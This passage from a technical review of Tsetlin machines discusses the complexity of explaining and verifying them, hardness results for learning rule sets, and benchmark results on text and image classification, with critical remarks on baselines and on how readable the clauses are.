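such sets, and the shortest rule set has that many terms and 3,879,876 literals. At ten seconds a term, reading it would take about 41 days without a break. A decision tree does no better, since it needs at least 705,432 leaves.

But "at least 11 of the 21 are true" is a clear sentence. The machine is easy to understand here because all its clauses have the same simple form, which a reader can summarize without listing cases. In practice, clauses differ in length and overlap irregularly, and they may have no such summary. A printed list of clauses then describes the model accurately, but a reader still has to work out what the clauses do together.

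The opposite can also happen, as in the loan model. Its eight rows reduce to two rules: approve if the debt is not high, or if the income is stable and there is no past default. These are the two positive clauses. The negative clauses never outvote a positive clause that fires, and at least one of them fires whenever neither positive clause does. This is hard to notice from the list.

### Sufficient reasons

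One exact way to explain a single decision is to give a sufficient reason, which is a set of feature values that guarantees that decision whatever values the other features take. In a good sufficient reason, no value can be dropped without losing the guarantee.

This solves the problem of the refused applicant with a stable income, a past default and high debt, for whom only the clause "D" fired. The default and the high debt together are a sufficient reason for the refusal, but neither is enough alone, so a notice based on this reason would correctly name both.

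The majority machine needs 11 true features to guarantee a yes. If 15 are true, any 11 of them are enough, so the decision has 1,365 shortest reasons. All of them are correct, so someone has to choose which one to give to the person affected.

One can always quickly find a crude sufficient reason for a Tsetlin machine's yes. It consists of all the literals in the positive clauses that fire, plus one false literal from each silent negative clause. With these literals fixed, the vote sum can't fall, whatever values the other features take. For a no, the positive and negative clauses swap roles. This method gives the right answer on the loan model, but with hundreds of clauses the reason may include almost every feature.

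Removing the superfluous features is the hard part. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares decision trees, linear models and neural networks by the worst-case difficulty of such tasks. *On the Computational Intelligibility of Boolean Classifiers* (Audemard, Bellart and colleagues, 2021) examines nine kinds of question about a model's decisions. All nine have fast algorithms for decision trees, but none does for rule sets or for the neural networks studied, unless P = NP.

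"Fast" here means polynomial time, where the running time is at most a fixed power of the input size. Nobody knows a fast algorithm that works in every case for NP-complete or coNP-complete problems, and most researchers believe none exists.

| Model | Check whether a set of values is a sufficient reason | Find a shortest sufficient reason |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | fast | fast |
| Decision tree | fast | NP-complete |
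| Rule set | coNP-complete | at least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Tsetlin machine | coNP-complete | at least as hard as NP-complete problems |
| Neural network with several layers | coNP-complete | harder still, by standard assumptions |

The results for the Tsetlin machine follow from those for rule sets, since adding two clauses turns any rule set into a vote. Checking a reason is therefore in the same complexity class for a Tsetlin machine as for a neural network, even though the Tsetlin machine's parts are much easier to read. These results describe the worst case, which may not be typical. Exact explanations may be easy to compute for a machine with a few dozen short clauses, but building a model from logic does not guarantee this.

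### Formal verification

A trained Tsetlin machine is close to the form that automated logic tools accept. In *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines*, Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues (2023) translate the whole machine into a propositional formula and run a SAT solver on it, a program that looks for true/false values that make a formula true.

Przybysz and colleagues translate a Tsetlin machine into a logical formula and prove that the formula gives exactly the same classification as the machine. The clauses translate directly, but counting votes requires extra variables. For each polarity, these variables keep a running total by recording whether at least j of the first i clauses fire. Further conditions then compare the two totals.

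A robustness test takes one input and uses the solver to search for a way to change the machine's answer by flipping at most ε features. If the solver proves that there is none, the machine is ε-robust for that input. The majority machine is 4-robust on an input with 15 true features, because changing its answer takes five flips, which bring the count down to ten. The guarantee covers every combination of up to ε flips, which ordinary testing could not do, but it applies only to the inputs checked.

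The flips must also produce inputs that could occur. In the thermometer code described earlier, a 42-year-old is 1, 1, 0, 0. Flipping the first feature gives 0, 1, 0, 0, which describes someone both under 25 and at least 35. Unless extra conditions rule out such inputs, a solver may report a weakness that no real person could trigger.

Przybysz and colleagues also check whether two machines always give the same answer, and they introduce a measure of how similar two machines are. A bank that retrains its model could use this to find out whether any decisions would change. The same translation can check whether a set of feature values is a sufficient reason for an answer. The solver keeps those values fixed, leaves the other features free and searches for a different answer. If there is none, the reason is sufficient. Starting from all the features and trying to drop them one at a time leaves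 a reason in which every feature is needed, and this takes one solver call per feature.

In experiments on handwritten digits and film reviews, Przybysz and colleagues found Tsetlin machines competitive in accuracy and robustness with binarised neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values. Researchers had already verified such networks with SAT solvers, so formal verification is not unique to rule-based models.

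Speed is the main limitation. Przybysz and colleagues describe worst-case time that grows exponentially with the number of parameters as unavoidable, because SAT is NP-hard. But NP-hardness alone never implied exponential time. That conclusion required a stronger assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which 3-SAT, a restricted form of SAT, needs time exponential in the number of variables. OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis in October 2026 with a machine-checked proof, which Fortnow (2026) discusses in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. The worst case can therefore be brought below exponential time, though no way to bring it down to polynomial time is known. The solvers people use may not become any faster as a result.

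### How hard it is to learn the clauses

A single AND is easy to learn from correct labels. Valiant (1984), in *A Theory of the Learnable*, gave a procedure that starts with every literal and deletes any that is false in an example labelled 1. There is a limit on how many examples this procedure needs, but the convergence theorems for Tsetlin machines give no such limit.

An OR of many ANDs seems to be much harder to learn. *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning DNF's* (Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz, 2016) gives a conditional proof that no polynomial-time method can learn all such formulas under every distribution of inputs. The condition is that no fast algorithm can certify that random K-SAT formulas have no solution, even when they contain many constraints.

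Their result applies to any kind of model the method produces, including Tsetlin machines and neural networks. It is consistent with the convergence theorems, which allow infinite time. But if the assumption is right, no one can prove that Tsetlin machines learn every rule set quickly. Real data may be much easier to learn from than the worst case.

Requiring the answer to be a rule set makes the task harder in a different sense. Alekhnovich, Braverman and colleagues (2008), in *The Complexity of Properly Learning Simple Concept Classes*, prove that no polynomial-time method can learn ORs of ANDs and always output an OR of ANDs unless NP = RP, which would mean that every problem in NP has a fast randomised algorithm. This result does not apply to Tsetlin machines, because they output a vote among clauses rather than an OR of ANDs.

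Votes may help with learning. Klivans and Servedio (2001), in *Learning DNF in Time 2^Õ(n^1/3)*, show that a weighted vote of ANDs can represent any OR of ANDs of moderate size over n features, using ANDs whose length grows roughly as the cube root of n. Their algorithm finds suitable weights in much less than exponential time, but it uses linear programming rather than automata, so its guarantee does not carry over to Tsetlin machines.

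Noise can make even one clause hard to learn. *Agnostic Learning of Monomials by Halfspaces Is Hard* (Feldman, Guruswami and colleagues, 2012) proves that even when a single AND agrees with, for example, 99% of the labels, finding a linear model that gets 51% right is NP-hard. The proof assumes the worst possible arrangement of errors, which is much harder to handle than the random label flips in the noisy XOR problem. The result covers Tsetlin machines whose clauses have one literal each, because these are linear models, but not machines with longer clauses.

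The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis does not formally affect these hardness results. Two of them depend on P ≠ NP or NP ≠ RP, which both remain open, since an algorithm can be faster than exponential and still far from polynomial. Daniely and Shalev-Shwartz's assumption also survives, because it rules out only polynomial-time algorithms. It seems less secure than before, though, because researchers had trusted the refuted hypothesis on similar grounds, after decades of work had produced no algorithm that broke it.

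*Superpolynomial Lower Bounds for Decision Tree Learning and Testing* (Koch, Strassle and Tan, 2023) showed that learning small decision trees takes more than polynomial time, assuming a randomised version of the hypothesis. The refutation disproves that version too. The bound could still be true, but it would need a new proof from a different assumption.

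## Experiments on text

Most experiments with Tsetlin machines on language involve classification, such as telling favourable film reviews from unfavourable ones or sorting news articles by topic. Language is difficult to capture in clauses because the meaning of a word depends on the words around it, and clauses usually test only whether words are present.

### Documents as true/false words

The usual encoding, a bag of words, has one true/false feature for each word in a chosen vocabulary. *Interpretability in Word Sense Disambiguation using Tsetlin Machine* (Yadav, Jiao and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with the sentences "Apple will launch iPhone 12 next year" and "I like apple more than orange". Removing very common words and reducing the rest to their stems leaves seven features.

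| Sentence | apple | launch | year | iphone | like | orange | more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple will launch… | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| I like apple… | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The encoding discards how often each word occurs and in what order, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" look identical. Features for short phrases restore a little of the order. For IMDb, a standard collection of 50,000 film reviews, Thambawita and colleagues used single words and two-word phrases, and kept the 5,000 features most closely associated with the labels. The phrase "not good" can then have its own feature, but that feature is false for "not a very good film".

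Synonyms are a bigger problem. "Superb" and "excellent" are unrelated features, so what a machine learns about one doesn't carry over to the other. Rare words often drop out altogether. *LLM-Guided Semantic Bootstrapping for Interpretable Text Classification with Tsetlin Machines* (Gao, Yadav and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "A crazy ride with a twisted ending". Preprocessing removed "crazy" and "twisted" as too rare, and the machine misclassified the review because "ride" and "ending" provided too little information.

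Clauses can recover some context by combining words. The word "apple" appears in both of the sentences above, but the clause "apple and not orange and not more" is true only for the one about the company. Yadav and colleagues trained machines to tell apart the senses of "apple", "Java", "spring" and "crane". The machines were more accurate than one version of fastText, a simple neural text classifier, and about as accurate as another version that used word vectors from a large web crawl. The researchers tested only four of the dataset's 20 words, though, and each word needed its own machine and labelled examples.

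### Film reviews

The most careful IMDb scores come from the library comparison by Thambawita and colleagues, which used published settings without tuning. Flat machines, whose clauses test the whole document at once, scored 88.29% with torchtsetlin and 88.39% with an older library, tmu. Both scores are five-run averages taken after the last pass through the training data.

A third library, PyTsetlinMachineCUDA, peaked near 88% in every run, but its scores rose and fell between passes, and its final scores averaged only 81.27%. If Thambawita and colleagues had reported the best pass instead of the last, the three libraries would have looked equally good.

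Some changes to the machine raise its accuracy. In *Drop Clause*, Sharma, Yadav and colleagues (2023) switch off a random selection of clauses for each pass, so that the remaining clauses have to learn to make up for the missing ones. Switching off three quarters of the clauses raised accuracy on IMDb from 87.2% to 91.27%.

*Fuzzy-Pattern Tsetlin Machine* (Hnilov, 2025) relaxes the requirement that every literal in a clause be true. One false literal stops an ordinary 20-literal clause from voting, but in Hnilov's version it only reduces the clause's vote from 20 to 19. On IMDb, Hnilov reached 90.15% accuracy with just two clauses, one for each class, and a limit of 64 literals per clause. At these settings, a clause's vote is essentially the number of its literals that are true, so the model works like two checklists and predicts the class whose list has more matches.

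Two checklists can do this well, which suggests that IMDb is largely a test of spotting telling words, a task that suits a bag of words. Hnilov's features, which included phrases of up to four words, also helped. With the same features, a weighted coalesced machine with 100 ordinary clauses scored 90.18%. This score and Hnilov's both come from the training pass that did best on the test data, so they are somewhat too high.

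| Model | Source | Accuracy on IMDb |
|---|---|---|
| Flat machine, torchtsetlin | Thambawita and colleagues | 88.29% |
| Flat machine, tmu | Thambawita and colleagues | 88.39% |
| Fuzzy machine, two clauses | Hnilov | 90.15% (best pass) |
| Weighted coalesced machine, 100 clauses | Hnilov | 90.18% (best pass) |
| Machine with dropped clauses | Sharma and colleagues | 91.27% |
| Convolutional neural network | Sharma and colleagues | 87.9% |
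| BERT-large | Sharma and colleagues | 95.4% |

BERT, a neural language model that Google released in 2018, first learns from a large amount of unlabelled text, and developers then fine-tune it on labelled examples. BERT-large gets 4.6% of the IMDb reviews wrong, compared with 8.7% for the machine with dropped clauses and 11.7% for the flat machines in the library comparison. Newer language models can gain at most another 4.6 points on IMDb, so it is a poor measure of progress since BERT.

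The gap is wider on short texts. A long review gives the machine many chances to find an informative word, while a single sentence may contain only one, and it may be rare. On SST-2, a set of short extracts from film reviews, Gao and colleagues list accuracies of 75.61% for a standard Tsetlin machine and 94.00% for BERT. A conventional method based on word frequencies scored 75.50%, so the machine's clauses added almost nothing.

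Some published comparisons use weak competitors. Sharma and colleagues report that their Tsetlin machine scored 92.75% on R52, a set of Reuters news stories in 52 categories, against 89.66% for BERT-large. But Gao and colleagues list 94.26% for BERT on the same dataset. The Drop Clause paper's conventional methods include a support vector machine with default settings, which scored 52.2% on a set of film reviews with two classes. Guessing would get about half right, so beating that score by a wide margin means little.

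### Opinions about one thing in a sentence

Word order matters more when a sentence contains two opinions. "The price is reasonable although the service is poor" is favourable about the price and unfavourable about the service, but the bag of words is the same for both. In *Human-Level Interpretable Learning for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2021) trained a Tsetlin machine to classify the opinion about one named thing, called the aspect.

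The researchers built much of the solution into the features. A published word list turns "reasonable" into "positive" and "poor" into "negative", which also avoids the synonym problem for words on the list. A second bag of words holds the aspect. Six more features record whether positive words, negative words or neither occur before and after the aspect. Another six record the overall sentiment of the text on each side, based on a second word list.

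On restaurant reviews, the Tsetlin machine averaged 76.40% accuracy, with a best score of 78.02%. The best neural network in the comparison reached 80.79%, and answering "positive" every time would have scored 65%. Logistic regression scored 75.38% with the same word features, so most of the machine's accuracy seems to come from those features rather than from the clauses.

The trained clauses contained more negated words than plain ones. Yadav and colleagues explain this with two favourable sentences about a laptop, one that mentions its "excellent condition" and one that calls its battery life "better". Without negated words, each sentence would need its own clause, but "laptop and not bad and not worst and not costly" covers both.

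Negated words may also help against spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that don't hold in general. Suppose most reviews that mention a certain director happen to be favourable. A clause that includes the director's name will then also count bad reviews of that director's films as favourable, while a clause that checks for the absence of "boring" and "awful" will not be affected by the name. In 2022 the same group proposed AND-rules with negation to make text classifiers robust to such correlations. However, a clause that checks only for absent words also fires on a hostile review that uses none of them.

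Dropping clauses during training is another possible defence. Sharma and colleagues found that machines trained this way were more robust to altered and corrupted test data. Their experiment doesn't show whether a machine relies on a director's name, since it could do so and still cope with damaged text.

### Passing messages between words

A more general way to represent word order is a graph, with a node for each word and links that record how far apart the words are. *The Tsetlin Machine Goes Deep* (Granmo, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2025) introduced the GraphTM, a Tsetlin machine that works on graphs. Each clause has one part for each layer, and messages between nodes connect the layers.

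The main example has two linked nodes that each hold a whole number, and the answer is yes if the sum is even. One clause can recognise when both numbers are even. For numbers up to 10, its first part is "not 1, not 3, not 5, not 7 and not 9", which is true at any node with an even number. Its second part requires a message from a neighbour where the first part is true.

Suppose the left node holds 2 and the right node holds 8.

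1. The machine tests the first part at each node, and it is true at both.
2. Each of these nodes sends the clause's message to its neighbour, so both inboxes now contain it.
3. The machine tests the second part at each node. It is true at both because the message has arrived.
4. The clause fires, since at least one node satisfies both parts, and it votes in the usual way.

If the right node holds 7 instead, only the left node sends a message. The left node satisfies the first part of the clause but receives no message, while the right node receives the message but fails the first part. No node satisfies both parts, so the clause does not match. Two odd numbers require a second clause.

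A flat clause could also express "both numbers are even" with ten negated literals, five for each position. The GraphTM's advantage is that it learns the test for an even number once and applies it at every node.

For text, Granmo and colleagues link every word to every other word and label each link with its distance and direction. A clause can then detect "not" two words before "good" anywhere in a review. A 200-word review has 39,800 links, counting each direction separately.

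The GraphTM experiments used IMDb, Yelp reviews and MPQA, a collection of annotated opinions. A GraphTM passes no messages at depth 1 and passes them once at depth 2.

| Dataset | Standard machine | GraphTM, depth 1 | GraphTM, depth 2 | Graph neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | 84.60% | 86.43% | 88.15% | 89.19% |
| Yelp | 86.69% | 84.15% | 85.24% | 84.16% |
| MPQA | 70.06% | 80.92% | 81.77% | 83.73% |

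The standard machine was a weak baseline on IMDb, which makes the GraphTM's improvement look substantial. The flat machines in the library comparison, which use no graph, scored slightly higher than the GraphTM's 88.15%. On Yelp, the standard machine beat both versions of the GraphTM and the neural network.

Comparing the two depths isolates the effect of the messages. On IMDb, the messages added 1.7 points, but each version's scores varied by about 2.1 points, so the difference could be chance. On MPQA, nearly all of the improvement had already appeared at depth 1, so it must come from the new encoding. These results give little reason to think that message passing helps much with sentiment, although it may do more on tasks where relations between words decide the answer.

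### Borrowing knowledge from neural networks

Neural networks learn from large amounts of unlabelled text that words such as "superb" and "excellent" have similar meanings, which links between words do not show. They store these similarities in word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers. In *Enhancing Interpretable Clauses Semantically using Pretrained Word Representation*, Yadav, Jiao and colleagues (2021) used GloVe embeddings to add similar words to a document's features. This raised accuracy on R52 from 84.62% to 89.14%.

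A Tsetlin machine can also learn word embeddings itself. It learns to predict whether a document contains a given word from the other words in it, and the clauses for that word then describe the words that tend to appear with it. A 2025 version also uses the counters of literals left out of the clauses, so that one round of training produces embeddings that can be reused for other tasks. Researchers have tested them on word similarity, sentiment and document clustering. These embeddings are easier to inspect than GloVe's, but each word still has only one, so "apple" has the same embedding whether it means the company or the fruit.

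BERT represents words in context, so it can supply more information. In *Clusters are All You Need*, Gao, Yadav and colleagues (2026) transfer some of BERT's knowledge to a Tsetlin machine in four steps.

1. BERT turns unlabelled news articles into lists of numbers, and a standard clustering algorithm sorts the articles into 200 groups.
2. A Tsetlin machine without negated literals learns to predict an article's group from its words.
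3. For each group, the words with the highest counters become keywords. About 20 per group worked best.
4. BERT assigns each labelled text to a group, and the group's keywords become true in that text's features. An ordinary Tsetlin machine then learns the final task from these extended features.

The experiments used AG News (four topics), New York Times articles (nine), the Wikipedia-based DBpedia (14), and two sets of Reuters stories, R8 (eight) and R52 (52).

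| Dataset | Standard machine | With BERT-large clusters | BERT-base | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 88.34% | 94.80% | 94.75% | 95.71% |
| New York Times | 88.50% | 93.72% | 93.83% | 94.82% |
| DBpedia | 98.20% | 99.10% | 99.29% | 99.38% |
| R8 | 96.16% | 97.92% | 97.49% | 98.28% |
| R52 | 84.62% | 95.27% | 94.26% | 94.32% |

The method beat BERT-large on R52 and trailed it by 0.3 to 1.1 points on the other four datasets. Gao and colleagues give the same margin of error, 0.64 points, for all five, which is very unlikely to be correct, so differences of less than a point deserve little weight. Some of the BERT scores also come from other papers' experiments.

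It is also unclear how much the clauses contribute to the accuracy. BERT first puts each article in one of 200 groups, and the group alone may be enough to predict the topic. The comparison does not include a baseline that tests this by giving every article the most common topic in its group.

The earlier method by Gao and colleagues does not need a language model to classify a text. GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, suggests reasons why a text might belong to a class, such as "positive because of the plot", and writes 200 examples of each. A Tsetlin machine learns keywords from these examples, and its clauses determine which keywords to add to a real text. Accuracy reached 92.10% on IMDb, compared with 93.46% for BERT. On SST-2, accuracy rose by almost ten points to 85.24%, still far below BERT's 94.00%. Gao and colleagues did not test which parts of the procedure caused the gains.

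Matching BERT is less impressive now than it would have been in 2018. On these topic datasets, a clause learner with help from a language model can sort articles about as well as BERT, which is eight years old. The tasks are also easy by current standards, since the word-frequency method already gets 97.37% on DBpedia. The datasets don't test other things that current language models can do, such as sorting texts into new categories from a written description alone, summarising them or answering questions about them.

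### Whether the clauses are still readable

Borrowed features make it less clear what a clause means. The cluster method's example for its final stage is a sentence about a soccer team's victory. BERT places it in a sports group, so the features "basketball" and "olympic" become true, although neither word is in the sentence. A clause that includes "basketball" is easy to read but gives a false impression of the text. "Basketball" is true only because BERT put the sentence in that group, and the clauses do not explain why BERT did so.

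The GPT-4o method has a similar problem. Gao and colleagues include the sentence "Talks between the two nations collapsed over unresolved objections" among its successes. The standard machine classified it as world news. The GPT-4o method added words such as "proposal" and "conflict", and a clause containing those two words changed the classification to business, which they count as correct. Neither word appears in the sentence, and someone who saw only the sentence might well prefer world news.

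In another example, "There was no evidence of immunosuppression", the method adds "immune" and "suppression" and links the sentence to the way cancers evade the immune system. It adds the same words whether or not there was evidence. A person can still trace these words to clauses, because no neural network takes part in the decision.

Some features have no readable meaning. Laishram and Biri, in *Neuro-Symbolic Relation Extraction in Agglutinative Languages*, use a graph neural network and a Tsetlin machine to find relations between people, places and events in Manipuri, an Indian language with little labelled data. One clause for the relation "affects" requires an event paired with a group, which makes sense, but it also requires EMB_POS_8, a true/false version of one of the neural network's internal numbers. When they reuse the clause to illustrate learning, they leave out EMB_POS_8, so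 the clause looks fully readable. Anyone auditing the system would need to know what EMB_POS_8 detects, which would require explaining the neural network.

A Tsetlin machine is therefore only as readable as its features. People can inspect and correct a public word list, like the one for restaurant reviews. If the features come from a neural network, part of the decision is still opaque, and readable clauses may make that easy to overlook.

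### Generating text

No clause learner appears to generate text so far. The model types in torchtsetlin cover classification, regression, image segmentation and graphs, but not text generation. Steerling-8B, the language model with a layer of readable concepts, generates text, but it is a neural network.

In principle, a coalesced Tsetlin machine could treat every possible next word as a class and choose the one with the most votes. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words and as many clauses as the torchtsetlin film-review model, it would need a billion clause weights. It would also need features that capture the order and meaning of the preceding text, and a bag of words discards most of that.

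## Experiments on images

A flat clause on an image ties every pattern to fixed pixels. If a clause requires two particular pixels to be bright, it matches a pen stroke there but not the same stroke a little further to the left, so the machine has to learn the stroke again for each position. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) avoids this by matching each clause against many parts of the image.

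### Clauses that scan an image

In a convolutional Tsetlin machine, each clause describes a small square patch. MNIST images are 28 × 28 pixels, and the patches in this experiment are 10 × 10. A patch can take 19 positions across the image and 19 down, so the machine compares each clause with 361 patches per image.

A clause can also include literals for the patch's position, which is encoded in a thermometer code with one feature per column position and one per row position. A clause therefore has 2 × (100 + 19 + 19) = 276 literals to choose from, compared with 1,568 for a flat clause over the whole image. One of the printed clauses for the digit 0 matches only patches in columns 1 to 6 and rows 6 to 8, which is the upper left of the digit. A clause with no position literals matches its pattern anywhere in the image.

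To classify an image, the machine does the following.

1. It compares every clause with every patch.
2. It takes an OR over the patches, so a clause fires if at least one patch matches.
3. It adds up the votes of the firing clauses as usual. A clause has the same vote whether one patch matches or fifty do.

Because a clause's output is an OR over patches, it can express "there is a horizontal edge near the top", but it can't count edges or require an edge in each of two distant patches. Only the vote sum combines evidence from different parts of the image. A single clause also can't express that a pattern is missing from the whole image, since a negated pixel applies only within one patch. Negative clauses partly make up for this by voting against a class when the pattern is present.

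Training uses the same Type I and Type II feedback as before. Those rules require one list of true and false literals, but a firing clause may match dozens of patches, so the machine picks one matching patch at random and uses its literals. Over many examples, this random choice spreads the clauses across different parts of the images. A clause that doesn't fire needs no patch, because Type I feedback pushes all its literals toward exclusion, whether they are true or false.

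The random choice of patch makes Type II feedback less direct than in a flat machine. Adding a literal that is false in the chosen patch stops the clause from matching that patch, but the clause may still match another patch in the same image. It can therefore take several rounds of feedback before the clause no longer matches any patch in the image.

Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues first tried the design on a two-dimensional version of noisy XOR. Each image has 4 × 4 random pixels, and the 2 × 2 patch in the upper right corner determines the class, which is 1 for a diagonal line and 0 for a horizontal or vertical one. With 40% of the training labels wrong, the convolutional machine averaged 99.99% accuracy and a simple convolutional neural network scored 91.05%. But a flat Tsetlin machine scored 99.12%. Because the pattern is always in the same corner, this test is of little use for measuring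 the benefit of matching a clause in many places.

### Digits and clothes

MNIST and Fashion-MNIST each have 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes. Fashion-MNIST replaces MNIST's digits with shoes, shirts and other items from a clothing catalogue.

| Model | Source | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat machine | Granmo and colleagues | 98.57% | 90.09% |
| Convolutional, 250 clauses per class | Granmo and colleagues | 98.82% | 88.25% |
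| Convolutional, 2,000 clauses per class | Thambawita and colleagues | 99.11% | 90.06% |
| Convolutional, 8,000 clauses per class | Granmo and colleagues | 99.33% | 91.18% |
| Convolutional, with dropped clauses | Sharma and colleagues | 99.45% | 92.5% |
| Simple convolutional neural network | Granmo and colleagues | 99.06% | 90.7% |
| PreActResNet-18, a deeper neural network | Granmo and colleagues | 99.56% | 92.00% |

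As with film reviews, the untuned scores from Thambawita and colleagues are the safest guide to what an ordinary user would get. The scores with dropped clauses are peak values, and all the neural-network scores come from other papers.

On these two datasets, clause learners are about as accurate as small neural networks and close to larger ones. On MNIST, the convolutional machine with 2,000 clauses per class misclassifies 89 of the 10,000 test images, and PreActResNet-18 misclassifies 44. Granmo and colleagues acknowledge that these datasets are rather simple for deep networks, and chose them to make interpretability easier to study. Good results on them are therefore weak evidence that clause learners would do well on photographs.

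### Colour photographs and dropped clauses

CIFAR-10 is a much harder test. It has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images of animals and vehicles, divided into ten classes. The images are in colour and measure only 32 × 32 pixels. A bird may be large or small, face either way and have any background, so no fixed arrangement of pixels identifies it. Booleanisation also loses more information when images are in colour. The simplest scheme reduces each red, green and blue value, which normally has 256 levels, to one bit.

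The first serious attempts date from 2020, when Mathisen and Smørvik reached 60.7% with a convolutional machine in a master's thesis at the University of Agder. Three years later, Sharma and colleagues reached 75.1% with Drop Clause, which switches off random clauses during training and also helped on film reviews.

Drop Clause resembles dropout, which switches off random units in a neural network during training. The software removes each clause with probability p for a whole pass through the training data, then makes a new random selection for the next pass. A missing clause casts no vote, so the vote totals for the examples it used to support fall short of the target T. The remaining clauses then receive more feedback from those examples and learn other patterns for the same images. All the clauses vote in the finished machine.

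| Probability of dropping a clause | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.3% | 69.3% | 35.5% |
| 0.1 | 99.3% | 70.5% | 39.5% |
| 0.25 | 99.45% | 73.2% | 42.6% |
| 0.5 | 99.35% | 75.1% | 45.2% |
| 0.75 | 98.2% | 72.6% | 40.8% |

CIFAR-100 has the same number of images as CIFAR-10 but divides them among 100 classes. The gains are largest on the two colour datasets, where Sharma and colleagues used 60,000 clauses. They first suspected that too many clauses were making the machine overfit, but accuracy fell when they used fewer, and making the clauses more varied worked better.

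Most of the neural networks in their comparison were unusual designs that scored only slightly higher than the Tsetlin machine, or lower. One of them, a binarised network built for formal verification, scored 63.45% on CIFAR-10. The exception was the maxout network from 2013, which is ten years older than Drop Clause. It scored 86.8% on CIFAR-10 and 59.52% on CIFAR-100, which put it 12 and 14 percentage points ahead of the Tsetlin machine.

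### Combining machines that see different features

Another approach is to train several machines, each on a different Boolean version of the same images. *TMComposites* (Granmo, 2023) combined four convolutional machines this way. One used local brightness thresholds, two used thermometer codes for colour with different patch sizes, and one used a histogram of gradients, which summarises the directions of the edges in each part of the image.

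The composite adds up the members' vote sums, but it first has to put them on the same scale. On CIFAR-10, the voting target T was 50 for the gradient machine and 1,500 for the colour machines, so the raw votes of the colour machines could swamp the others. For each machine t, Granmo finds the difference between its largest and smallest vote sums over all images and classes,

α_t = (largest vote sum) − (smallest vote sum),

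and divides its vote sums by α_t. The composite chooses the class with the largest total.

Suppose machine A's vote sums range from −500 to 500, so its α is 1,000, and machine B's range from −20 to 30, so its α is 50.

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Machine A, raw votes | 200 | 100 |
| Machine B, raw votes | 5 | 20 |
| Raw total | 205 | 120 |
| Machine A, divided by 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Machine B, divided by 50 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
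| Normalised total | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The raw total favours cat, but the normalised total favours dog because machine B's margin for dog is large relative to its usual vote sums. A weakness of this formula is that one extreme vote sum raises a machine's α and so reduces its influence on every image.

The method works only if answers with larger vote sums are more often correct. To check this, Granmo ranked the CIFAR-100 test images by the threshold machine's highest vote sum. Accuracy rose with the vote sum and reached 100% among the top-ranked images. Vote sums can therefore rank images usefully even though they are poorly calibrated as probabilities. The threshold machine seemed to do best on large shapes and the colour machine on coloured textures, but Granmo's evidence is only a few example images.

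The accuracy figures are more convincing. On CIFAR-10, the four machines each scored between 57.0% and 63.5%, and together they scored 75.1%. On CIFAR-100, the gradient machine scored only 25.4% alone, yet adding it to the other three raised their accuracy from 50.3% to 52.2%. The full composite reached 93.0% on Fashion-MNIST.

Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024), in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, extended this to 22 machines, which they call specialists. They made eleven designs from seven ways of turning images into true/false features, some with several patch sizes. They trained each design twice, once on the original images and once with mirrored copies added. The composite scored 82.8% on CIFAR-10, and in July 2025 *Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* still named this the best Tsetlin machine result. No higher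 score seems to have appeared since.

Grønningsæter and colleagues also measured how accuracy grows with the number of clauses.

| Clauses per class in each specialist | Total clauses | Best single design (5 × 5 colour patches) | Composite of 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 440,000 | 64.5% | 79.5% |
| 4,000 | 880,000 | 66.8% | 80.6% |
| 8,000 | 1.76 million | 69.1% | 81.5% |
| 16,000 | 3.52 million | 71.7% | 82.2% |
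| 32,000 | 7.04 million | 73.7% | 82.7% |
| 64,000 | 14.08 million | 75.4% | 82.8% |

The totals are for the whole composite. The paper defines the clause setting as a number per class, so the largest composite has 22 × 10 × 64,000 = 14.08 million clauses. If the setting covered all ten classes together, that total would be 1.4 million.

Different encodings help more than extra clauses. The smallest composite has 44,000 clauses per class and scores 79.5%, while a single specialist with 64,000 per class scores 75.4%. Multiplying the composite's clauses by 32 gained 3.3 points, but the last doubling gained only 0.1, so more clauses alone look unlikely to take this design much beyond 83%.

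The composite is also too large for anyone to check clause by clause. At ten seconds a clause, reading 14.08 million clauses would take about four and a half years without a break, and even 1.4 million would take over five months. The clauses also refer to several versions of the image. A literal in one specialist may concern a colour level, while a literal in another concerns an edge that a separate program detected. Methods for drawing clauses as pictures can summarise some of this.

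### GraphTM on images

The GraphTM, which passes messages between the nodes of a graph, scored 70.28% on CIFAR-10, compared with 66.42% for a coalesced convolutional machine with the same settings. The improvement probably comes from extra features, as Granmo and colleagues suggest. The GraphTM received both brightness thresholds and colour thermometers, while the other machine received only the thresholds. The GraphTM's nodes exchanged no messages in this experiment, because each image patch was a separate node with no links. The abstract of the GraphTM paper still presents the result as a gain for the new design.

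The GraphTM did worse on the other two datasets in that experiment, scoring 98.42% against 98.93% on MNIST and 87.07% against 91.57% on Fashion-MNIST. Granmo and colleagues call these results comparable, but that is hard to accept for the 4.5-point gap on Fashion-MNIST.

A separate test did use links, representing each MNIST digit as a graph of small regions with links between neighbours. With 60,000 clauses, the GraphTM scored 89.24%, while two graph neural networks scored 75.62% and 91.11%. This is reasonable for a graph learner, but the ordinary convolutional machine does far better on the original pixels.

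### Faces

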